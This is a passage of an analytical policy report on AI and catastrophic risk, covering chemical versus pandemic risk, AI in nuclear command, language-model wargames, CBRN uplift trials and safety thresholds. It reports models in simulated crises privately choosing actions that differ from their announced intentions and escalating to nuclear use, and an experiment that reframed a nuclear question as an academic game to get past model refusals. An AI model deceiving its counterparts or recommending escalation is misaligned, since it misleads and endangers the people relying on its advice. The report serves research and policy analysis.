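Hersman and Nelson mainly argue that pandemic viruses are a poor proxy for the other risks in this category. Making a nerve agent such as sarin involves entirely different steps from making a virus, so a model that fails a virology test might still be good at the relevant chemistry. Some companies publish the results of pandemic tests but give no details about chemical or explosive attacks. Hersman and Nelson think this is partly because the companies lack classified information about what real attackers are trying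 to do. They propose partnerships in which cleared staff from governments and companies would share what each side knows.

They also argue that smaller plots can be early warnings. Someone who uses AI to plan a chemical attack today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow", and monitoring only for pandemics would miss that person. This is plausible but speculative. Aum Shinrikyo pursued both kinds of weapon, but in roughly the opposite order. It tried biological agents first, failed to cause mass casualties, and then killed more than a dozen people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

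If safety teams have time for only one danger, there is a good argument for choosing pandemics, because they could kill millions. To do harm on a large scale with a chemical, attackers would have to make a lot of it and expose many people to it, and Bajema and Zarka's respondents thought that both would stay difficult. The harm from a transmissible disease isn't limited in this way, because each infected person can infect others. A chemical attack is also over within hours or days, and hospitals elsewhere can take in the injured, whereas a pandemic can fill every hospital at once.

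Some of the apparent disagreement comes from different meanings of "serious". Hersman and Nelson want more attention for threats that are "more probable", while the argument from scale gives most weight to the worst outcome. This choice can change which threat ranks first. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chemical attack has a 1 in 10 chance of happening in any year and would kill 20 people, while an engineered pandemic has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would kill 10 million.

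| Invented example | Chemical attack | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 20 | 10 million |
| Expected deaths a year (chance × deaths) | 2 | 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one in ten years | About 65% | About 0.1% |

The chemical attack is 1,000 times as likely as the pandemic, but the pandemic would cause 500 times as many expected deaths. A police chief accountable for the next ten years might reasonably prepare for the chemical attack. A government that wants to save the most lives on average would spend more on preventing the pandemic, even though the decade will almost certainly pass without one and the money will look wasted.

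The pandemic's lead in expected deaths is large, but it depends on the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic, which nobody can measure. There have been enough chemical attacks to estimate roughly how often they occur. Engineered pandemics have no such record, and experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred on how likely they are. If the estimate of 1 in 10,000 a year is a hundred times too high, the pandemic still leads, with 10 expected deaths a year against 2 for chemical attacks. The lead would disappear if the true chance were 1 in 5 million.

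The totals also don't measure how much AI adds to each risk, which is what matters for AI policy. Most of each risk might exist without AI. Suppose that AI doubles the chance of the chemical attack, adding two expected deaths a year. If it also raises the chance of the pandemic by 1%, that adds ten, and the pandemic is still the greater concern. If it raises the chance of the pandemic by only 0.1%, that adds one, and the chemical attack is the greater concern. So an analyst can believe that pandemics are by far the larger danger and still find that AI's contribution to chemical attacks deserves more attention.

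Hersman and Nelson's argument about proxies holds whichever ranking is right. The pandemic ranks higher in the example on the assumption that a chemical attack kills 20 people. If a new model helped attackers kill 20,000 instead, at the same probability, the expected deaths would rise from 2 to 2,000 a year and the chemical attack would overtake the pandemic. A virology test could not reveal that change. A developer with a small budget could therefore follow the argument from scale and spend most of it on pandemic viruses, but would still need a separate chemical test to know whether that split was right.

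## Separating AI in nuclear command from AI that helps make weapons

"AI and nuclear risk" can mean two different problems. One is that AI could help someone make a nuclear weapon, where the main obstacle is getting fissile material. The other is that, in the nine states that already have nuclear weapons, AI could cause a warning system to make a mistake or a crisis to move faster than the people in charge can think. Evidence about one problem is of little use in assessing the other.

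Proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states or groups that lack them. Analysts of proliferation study whether AI helps these actors overcome the barriers to acquiring nuclear weapons. The experts Bajema and Zarka surveyed thought AI does little about one barrier, the lack of fissile material. Evidence on whether AI helps comes from tests of what models can do and from the history of weapons programmes. The remedies include guarded stockpiles, inspections, export controls and safeguards on the models.

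The risk of escalation involves states that already have nuclear weapons. The evidence comes from past false alarms, simulated crises, and the little that armed forces disclose. Governments can respond with independent sensors, more time for leaders to decide, and agreements with rivals.

The two problems can still affect each other. The Global Challenges Foundation warns that AI in nuclear command could erode second-strike confidence, a state's belief that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. A government that lost this confidence might build more warheads, and a neighbour without nuclear weapons might begin to want them.

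### Where AI advises and where it acts

Nuclear command, control and communications covers six functions, and AI could advise or act in each of them.

| Function | What happens | AI as adviser | AI as actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sensors look for signs of an attack | Points out a possible launch, or preparations for one | Discards readings that it classes as harmless |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the signs are real | Estimates how likely an attack is, and of what type | Raises the alert level |
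| Planning | Staff prepare possible responses | Compares the likely results of each | Removes options before the leader sees them |
| Communication | Messages pass between leaders and forces | Reports which links still work | Reroutes messages, or rejects an order as fake |
| Authorisation | A leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Recommends a response | Gives the order |
| Execution | Crews carry out the order | Tells crews which missiles are ready | Launches a missile, or steers it to its target |

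Public debate focuses on AI giving the order to launch. Alice Saltini, who wrote the nuclear section of the compendium by Reinhold and colleagues, expects nuclear states to be more interested in the first three functions. AI could study satellite images for launch preparations, tell one type of attack from another, and evaluate possible responses. Because sensors now produce so much data, AI could also vet possible launches before anyone informs a country's leaders.

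This vetting is hard to classify. The software launches nothing, so most people would call it decision support, but if it dismisses a signal that no officer looks at, it has made a decision, and the leader cannot correct a mistake that nobody reported. Some automated action in nuclear command is fairly uncontroversial, such as missile guidance, which computers have handled since the Cold War. An analyst therefore has to say which function a system performs as well as how much autonomy it has.

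There is little public evidence of how far any state has integrated AI into nuclear command. Saltini found that the United States was the most open of the nuclear states, but found no official American document that specifically set out a role for AI in nuclear command. In October 2024 the head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, said the command was considering "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" for modernising its nuclear command systems, with a human in the loop. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2022 Defense Department strategy for linking information across the armed forces. The strategy relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming data, and one of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command.

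Such links make it harder to say where nuclear command ends. An ordinary intelligence platform may lie outside it and still supply the information a president acts on. Saltini points out that a malfunction in such a platform, or data that an enemy has tampered with, could influence a nuclear decision even if the nuclear systems themselves contained no AI.

She also sharply distinguishes the rule-based software that states have used since the Cold War from deep learning, the layered neural networks behind today's chatbots and image recognition. Deep-learning models can report, with high confidence, objects that are not there. Their reasoning is hard to inspect, which matters especially when an officer has only minutes to check it. They also give hackers new ways to break in, and they may pursue a goal in ways that nobody intended.

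Saltini thinks AI in nuclear command is most useful for narrow tasks with a backup, and proposes that no failure of the AI should be able to cause a catastrophe. This is a good standard, but a backup meets it only if its failures are independent of the AI's. Two neural networks trained on the same launch data might make the same mistake at the same moment, and an officer would take their agreement as confirmation.

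### The 1983 alarm and Perimeter

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that he did not trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators concluded that sunlight on high clouds had registered on the satellites as the flames of rocket engines.

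The alarm and Petrov's part in it are well established. How close the world came to war is disputed, since other officers and the political leaders would still have had to believe the warning and act on it.

The software did not learn from data, so a study limited to modern machine learning would exclude this rare evidence of how a person behaves when a machine reports a nuclear attack. Petrov had a second kind of sensor to consult and a reason to doubt the first, and both would matter just as much if the alert came from a neural network. The error came from sunlight at an angle that the software's rules did not anticipate, and Saltini notes that rule-based systems become unreliable in such situations. Neural networks have a similar weakness with events unlike their training data, and engineers may find their failures much harder to diagnose.

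Perimeter, also called the "dead hand", is a Soviet system for retaliating after an attack has killed the country's leaders. Its well-documented central mechanism is a set of command missiles that fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces. Soviet forces tested the system in 1984 and put it into service soon afterwards. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said publicly that it was still in service.

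Accounts differ on how much of the decision Perimeter automates. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command, said that leaders would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the military leadership was lost, a small crew in a deep bunker would decide whether to launch the command missiles. Other Soviet insiders have described a version that could act without a crew, but it is unclear whether they meant a system in service or a design that leaders rejected. Outsiders do not know how Russia has modified Perimeter since.

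*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If Yarynich was right, this overstates the precedent, because people would still decide whether to launch after the machinery checked the conditions and before it transmitted the order. Even so, Perimeter shows that a government under enough pressure will hand much of the launch process to machines, and that this does not require machine learning.

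### What the promises cover

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The promises sound alike but apply to different functions.

| Commitment | Wording or substance | Does it reach warning and planning software? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022 | Human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Yes, if the software is "critical" to informing the decision | Working paper for a treaty conference |
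| United States and China, November 2024 | To "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Joint affirmation by the two presidents |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of orders and the need for human action to carry them out | Not explicitly | Statement of policy in a statute |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | Yes | Resolution, not binding |

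The events of 1983 show the gap in the American and Chinese affirmation. If Petrov had passed on the warning and the Soviet leadership had ordered a launch, the leaders would have been wrong about what was happening. But a promise of human control over the decision would still have been kept, because humans would have made it. A state that replaced Petrov with a neural network would not break that promise either.

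The American statute also covers communication to some extent, because software used to check whether an order is genuine could compromise one of the safeguards the statute protects. It has no express rule for software used to warn a president that an attack is under way.

The 2022 wording is broader because it includes the word "informing". Warning software and programs that rank options both inform nuclear decisions. But each government can decide for itself which actions are "critical", and an officer who approves every alert without looking would arguably count as involved. Given what is known about automation bias, a commitment that covers warning centres may still change little there.

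The UN General Assembly went furthest in its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demanded human control over nuclear command systems as a whole, "including those that integrate" AI, so the demand also applies to old rule-based software. It separately urged nuclear states to publish policies under which systems that use AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

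*Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that every nuclear weapons state opposed the nuclear resolution or abstained. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted in favour, 44 abstained, and nine voted against, including France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among the nine, so it must have abstained. A broader resolution on military AI had more support in the committee votes a few weeks earlier. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives those votes as 166 to 5 for the broader resolution and 115 to 8 for the nuclear one.

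France, the United Kingdom and the United States all voted against the resolution, although their own wording from 2022 covers much of the same ground. A vote against it therefore does not mean that a state supports letting machines launch missiles. The safer conclusion is that nuclear states accept human control when they can word and interpret the commitment themselves.

Counting signatures can also overstate states' commitments on nuclear weapons. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that originally included human control over nuclear use, but it dropped that passage in November. Saltini reports, from unnamed American officials, that some states wanted to join but feared the wording would make nuclear weapons look legitimate. By September 2024, 55 states had endorsed the declaration, but endorsing the revised text is not a promise about nuclear weapons.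 Saltini adds that there is no simple way to verify such a promise, because states keep the relevant systems secret.

### Language models as national leaders

No public experiment shows how AI performs inside a real nuclear command. Researchers have instead asked language models to play the leaders of nuclear states. The best-known recent example is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026).

Payne used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides were fictional powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions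 that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, and 16 games (76%) reached strategic nuclear threats. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight available concessions in any game.

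Payne ranked the actions on a ladder and counted everything from a limited nuclear strike upwards as nuclear use. Two of the higher steps are only threats, so a game could count towards the 95% without any weapon being detonated. Full strategic war occurred three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action and a simulated accident escalated it to full war. These accidents gave nuclear-level actions a 5% to 15% chance of moving up by one to three steps. Only Gemini chose full strategic war deliberately, in a scenario whose briefing warned that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation".

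The scoring also rewarded escalation. In general, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that simply played well would therefore have escalated. But the scoring cannot fully explain the models' behavior, because GPT-5.2 played under the same rules and mostly held back in games without a deadline. It crossed the nuclear-use line in 17% of those games and lost all of its contests with other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the line every time and won 75%. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

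League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result. The analysts, who work at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, let AI players set their own aims in a border dispute and describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the objectives of a game, rather than the models' dispositions, cause the escalation. They present this as a hypothesis to test because they ran each version only a few times and changed more than one thing from Payne's design.

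Another possible explanation is the training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, observe that the classic writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with far less on how to accept defeat or end a war. States also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn from the threats without the private doubts.

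Small changes to a prompt can also affect what a model recommends. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a study in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. The experiment presented the choice as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear launch.

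The 95% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a deployed system would recommend nuclear use. Payne's models played leaders trying to defeat a rival, and nobody could overrule them. Warning software doesn't play a leader or try to defeat a rival, people can overrule it, and it may not be a language model. A planning assistant would be more like Payne's models, but its users could reject its advice, and its developers would presumably have adapted it to the job. Panda and Reddie are also right that games between models provide evidence about models but reveal little about how human leaders would behave.

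The games are better evidence that a model's restraint in one setting does not guarantee restraint in another. A defence ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have approved it as a cautious adviser. But the model behaved very differently under a deadline, which is when the ministry would need its advice in a real crisis.

Predicting an adversary's next move is the part of the study closest to decision support, but it has attracted less attention. A military might give this task to AI, and every model in Payne's games had to do it on each turn. Claude's predictions were close to the opponent's actual move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. The models badly underestimated the opponent in 6% to 11% of predictions, and some of these errors came just before a nuclear attack. In one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint and predicted a conventional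 offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes that turn.

Even these predictions were about other language models, which may be easier or harder to predict than a foreign government. To learn how such advice would affect officers' decisions in a command post, researchers would have to run a simulated crisis, give some officers AI advice that includes deliberate errors, and compare their decisions with those of officers who had no AI.

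## Stating whose ability rises, at which stage and compared with what

In an experiment where officers differed only in whether they had AI advice, researchers could attribute any difference in their decisions to that advice. Claims that AI helps people make weapons need the same kind of comparison. An analyst who reports uplift has to say whose ability rose, in which part of the work, and what the same person could have done without the AI.

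### Differences and ratios

Suppose 2% of beginners can complete a laboratory task with internet search, and 8% can do it with a chatbot as well. The uplift is six percentage points as a difference, or fourfold as a ratio. If the chatbot raises success on an easier task from 50% to 80%, the difference is 30 points but the ratio is only 1.6. Quoting only the ratio for the first task and only the difference for the second would make both results sound more alarming.

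The difference in success rates is a better guide to harm than the ratio, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. If 100 people try each task, the chatbot adds six successes on the first and 30 on the second. Ratios are convenient for combining stages of work, but they are unstable when hardly anyone succeeds without AI. If the beginners' success rate with internet search were 1% instead of 2%, the fourfold uplift would become eightfold.

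### Novices and experts

Most trials measure whether AI helps novices do what experts can already do, not whether it extends what experts can do. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, define uplift as a gain for non-experts. They argue that experts could plan an attack without AI, and that developers want to know whether a model creates new attackers. They also exclude most people with no relevant education, who probably could not act on the model's advice.

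This makes sense for a developer with that question, but it leaves out some of the people most likely to succeed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* recounts that investigators concluded the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to use it. A trial with novices is weak evidence of how much AI would help someone like that. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so AI could help an expert more than a novice. It could also help in ways that a success rate does not measure, such as letting the expert finish in three months instead of a year.

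Trials with experts are harder to run. In a post published by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the largest laboratory trial explains that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success in novel research is harder to define. He wants researchers to begin piloting trials with experts now.

### Compared with what

The least demanding baseline is a person with no tools. Almost any model, or even a library, looks dangerous by that standard.

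Most trials use internet search instead. That baseline is becoming artificial, because search engines now show AI-written answers and few real attackers would avoid them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had to block those answers with firewalls to create an internet-only group.

The third possibility is to compare a new model with one that people can already use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of this kind. Novices had five hours to write a plan for a biological weapon, using either an early version of the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing model from another developer. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

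Reflection's baseline suits a company deciding whether to release a model, because Kimi K3 would still be available if Beam were withheld. But it can hide a large change that happens in small steps. If each of five successive models raised novices' success rate by 20% over the one before, the fifth would bring it to about 2.5 times the original baseline, yet every developer could truthfully report a modest increase. A government deciding whether this class of models needs safeguards should therefore also ask for the comparison with internet search.

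### Multiplying the stages

An analyst needs a model of the whole pathway to judge how much uplift at one stage matters. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling*, Chin traces the route to harm from a hazard (a model with dangerous capabilities) through an event (the release of an agent) to a consequence (mass injury and death). For a biological weapon, the route starts with the release of a design tool, which an attacker then uses to design, produce and release an agent. Chin's diagram of the route helps policymakers see where they could intervene, for example by limiting the tool's capabilities early on or reducing the severity of an outbreak later.

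Chin does not assign probabilities to the steps, but an analyst can add them. The table below gives invented chances that a group succeeds at each of the five stages that Bajema and Zarka used. The group's chance of completing all five is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1.35%.

| Stage | Invented chance of success | Overall chance if AI made this stage certain |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 0.9 | 1.5% |
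| Acquisition | 0.5 | 2.7% |
| Production | 0.3 | 4.5% |
| Weaponisation | 0.2 | 6.75% |
| Delivery | 0.5 | 2.7% |

Perfect help with research adds only 0.15 percentage points to the overall chance of success, because the group was already likely to succeed at that stage. Doubling the chance of success at production, from 0.3 to 0.6, raises the overall chance by 1.35 points to 2.7%, nine times the gain from research help, even though production would still fail 40% of the time. Excellent answers to research questions can therefore raise the overall chance less than mediocre help with a stage that usually fails.

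The multiplication is valid if each figure is the chance of completing a stage among groups that completed the earlier ones. Gupta and colleagues asked for such judgements by telling their expert raters to assess each stage as if the previous stages had succeeded. Analysts go wrong when they multiply average success rates from separate studies as if the stages were independent.

Stages are not independent when the same skill or money helps with all of them. Suppose half of all groups are competent and have a 90% chance of succeeding at each of five stages, while the other half have a 10% chance. The average at every stage is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives an overall chance of about 3%. The true chance is about 30%, and nearly all the successes come from the competent half.

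AI can also affect several stages at once. If it raised every chance in the table by a fifth, with research capped at 100%, the overall chance would be 3.1%, higher than if it doubled the chance at any one stage. AI that only saves time could also raise a group's chance of success by allowing more attempts. A group with a 30% chance per attempt at production has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. But a gain at one stage can reduce the chance of success at another, because a group that buys more equipment to improve production is easier for the police to notice.

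### From written plans to the laboratory

The early controlled trials examined written plans. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with internet access alone and some with a language model as well. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability, and RAND wrote that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. With so few teams, the exercise could have missed a sizeable effect, and Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating it as conclusive. The exercise is now mainly of historical interest because the models dated from the summer of 2023.

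Later studies of computer-based work found much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested ten people without scientific backgrounds on written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds on longer tasks that needed programming. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that, across eight sets of tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. However, a novice who copies a model's answer scores as well as the model, so a high score does not prove that the novice could use the answer in a laboratory.

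Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of hands-on work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that model parts of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests.

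Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions for the tasks, and they had to work out which materials to use. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 novices with AI models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost identical. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

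Success was much rarer than expected. The researchers had planned for rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. In a companion survey, subject specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

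### One trial, several headlines

The same trial can support very different reports, depending on which outcome the writer chooses.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | A headline it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | AI does not help novices make a virus |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | AI's help with cells falls short of statistical significance |
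| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | AI significantly improves novices' laboratory work |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | 1.4 times the internet rate | Baseline | AI raises novices' success by 40% |
| Steps at which more of the group succeeded | 21 of 22 | 1 of 22 | AI takes novices further at nearly every step |

The first row deserves priority because the researchers committed to it before seeing any results, so they could not have picked it to suit a conclusion. But it rests on nine successes and does not prove that AI is useless in the laboratory. The comparison of regular attenders drops 25 people after random assignment, so the two groups may differ in more than their access to AI. The pooled estimate uses more of the data, but its interval includes the possibilities that AI made no difference or even hindered participants somewhat.

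Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that a large effect is unlikely and that there are signs of a modest one. That is a fair reading for mid-2025 models. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, which is another sign of modest help.

The trial also covers only part of the pathway. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The result is therefore mainly evidence about production, and it provides no evidence on whether AI would help someone acquire the materials unnoticed or turn a virus into a weapon.

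### Whether laboratory skill can be written down

If making a biological weapon depends on tacit knowledge, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy, a chatbot that can only supply words should have limited use. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors, and that AI models lack the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate procedures need.

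In the RAND essay *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and identify elements of his success that a language model can describe in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 and found that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that existing models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

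Their dialogues are good evidence of what the models could explain, but there was no comparison group and no novice tried to follow the advice. The Norwegian case can also be used to argue that the uplift from AI is smaller, because the man worked years before chatbots existed. If written sources were enough for him, a determined person could already do a lot without AI.

Tacit knowledge is also less fixed than either side sometimes implies. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology had already eroded parts of it. The laboratory trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Apparently, some skills that are hard to describe in text are easier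 to learn from video.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, working with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, published a reanalysis of the trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They studied participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task, which begins with choices that people can make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 people completed the task, the original count had made a lack of practical laboratory skill appear to be the obstacle.

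In the corrected figures, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, 33 of those used the right ones, 29 of those also chose a workable method, and 12 of those succeeded. The overall success rate was therefore 78% × 55% × 88% × 41%, or about 16%. If better advice had led all 60 to the right materials and method, and 41% of them had still succeeded in the lab, the overall rate would have doubled to about 32%.

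That projection is probably too high, because the people who made the right choices may also have been the most careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed for some other reason. Still, the reanalysis weakens the case for tacit knowledge as the main explanation, because better models can fix wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. They expect that future trials might find more uplift, but only a new trial can show whether novices would succeed more often.

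### Newer models and the other weapons

Nobody appears to have published a completed laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Reflection reports that its own trials are at an early stage. Part of the delay, according to METR's post, is that a careful trial takes many weeks, while a company may have only days between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running. The post proposes a separate series of trials about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, but according to the post, skilled staff are a bigger constraint than money.

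There appears to be no published hands-on trial for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, judging by Gupta and colleagues' comparison of earlier human studies, in which every laboratory trial concerned biology. Their own study comes closest, but it stops at written plans.

Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with limited knowledge of the relevant field and assigned them to one of the four weapon types. One group wrote plans with a pre-release model and another with an ordinary search engine. A third used the search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which involved AI. The researchers counted uplift as material if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the rating scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

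The study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Biology, which other researchers have focused on most, gave the least cause for concern. The developers then changed the model and its filters, and reported that a retest no longer showed uplift above the limits. The company whose model was tested helped produce the study, and the ratings are experts' guesses about plans that nobody carried out. Even so, the study supports Hersman and Nelson's point that testing models on viruses is a poor proxy for testing them on other types of weapon.

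The results also show that a model can be highly capable in a field yet give its users little uplift. In chemistry, experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level 69% of the time, but its users' plans were not materially better than those of people with a search engine. A developer who tested only the quality of the answers would have ranked chemistry as the greatest concern of the four.

### From uplift to risk

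Bajema and Zarka point out that even a large uplift adds no danger unless somebody wants to attack. Chin allows for this by classifying a model's dangerous capabilities as a hazard, which may or may not lead to harm. He also records intent separately from competence, which is whether the harm comes from a model that works or one that fails.

Past plots show that intent is not enough either. Gupta and colleagues cite a database with 387 chemical plots in which somebody apparently meant to release an agent. About 55% led to actual use, and about 3% caused 100 or more casualties. Of 89 biological plots, about 26% led to use and none caused that many casualties. These figures omit undiscovered plots, but plainly many people who wanted to cause mass harm have lacked the means. Uplift matters because it could help such people succeed.

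If ten groups attempt an attack over a decade and AI doubles each group's chance of success from the 1.35% in the earlier example to 2.7%, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.135 to 0.27. If only one group tries, the uplift is the same but the expected number rises by a tenth as much. Laboratory trials cannot measure the number of attempts, because their participants are volunteers with no wish to hurt anyone. Participants may also try less hard than an attacker would, but they do not have to hide their work or find their own equipment. METR acknowledges in its post that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

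Forecasters expect risk to rise less than proportionally with uplift. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they judged a human-caused outbreak only twice as likely if a future trial found fivefold uplift. This may be because a novice who succeeds in the laboratory would still face the other stages of an attack.

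Another limit of trials with novices is that many human-caused outbreaks would not involve novices, because states, experts or laboratory accidents could cause them. For example, if novices accounted for a quarter of the original risk and AI made their part five times as large, the total risk would double (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2). Even a perfect trial with novices would then leave three-quarters of the original risk unexamined.

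## Setting the level of risk that triggers action

A developer with a good estimate of uplift still has to decide how much is too much. Large AI companies mostly decide in advance by publishing safety policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise to act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle as "if-then", meaning that if a model exceeds a certain capability, the company introduces stricter safeguards. Each "if" contains a definition of harm. When that definition omits a weapon, a kind of attacker or a size of attack, testers can find a danger that the policy doesn't require the company to act on.

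### The texts side by side

Governments also define harm to set the level of risk that triggers action. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set numerical thresholds for catastrophic harm. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. The code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

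The company thresholds in the table come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) and the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the OpenAI framework was on the way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still relied on the 2025 edition on 1 September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes new safety reviews at each stage of development. The OpenAI thresholds in the table may have been replaced, so they need checking before use.

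| Text | Weapon types | Actor | Baseline | Known or novel weapon | Size of harm |
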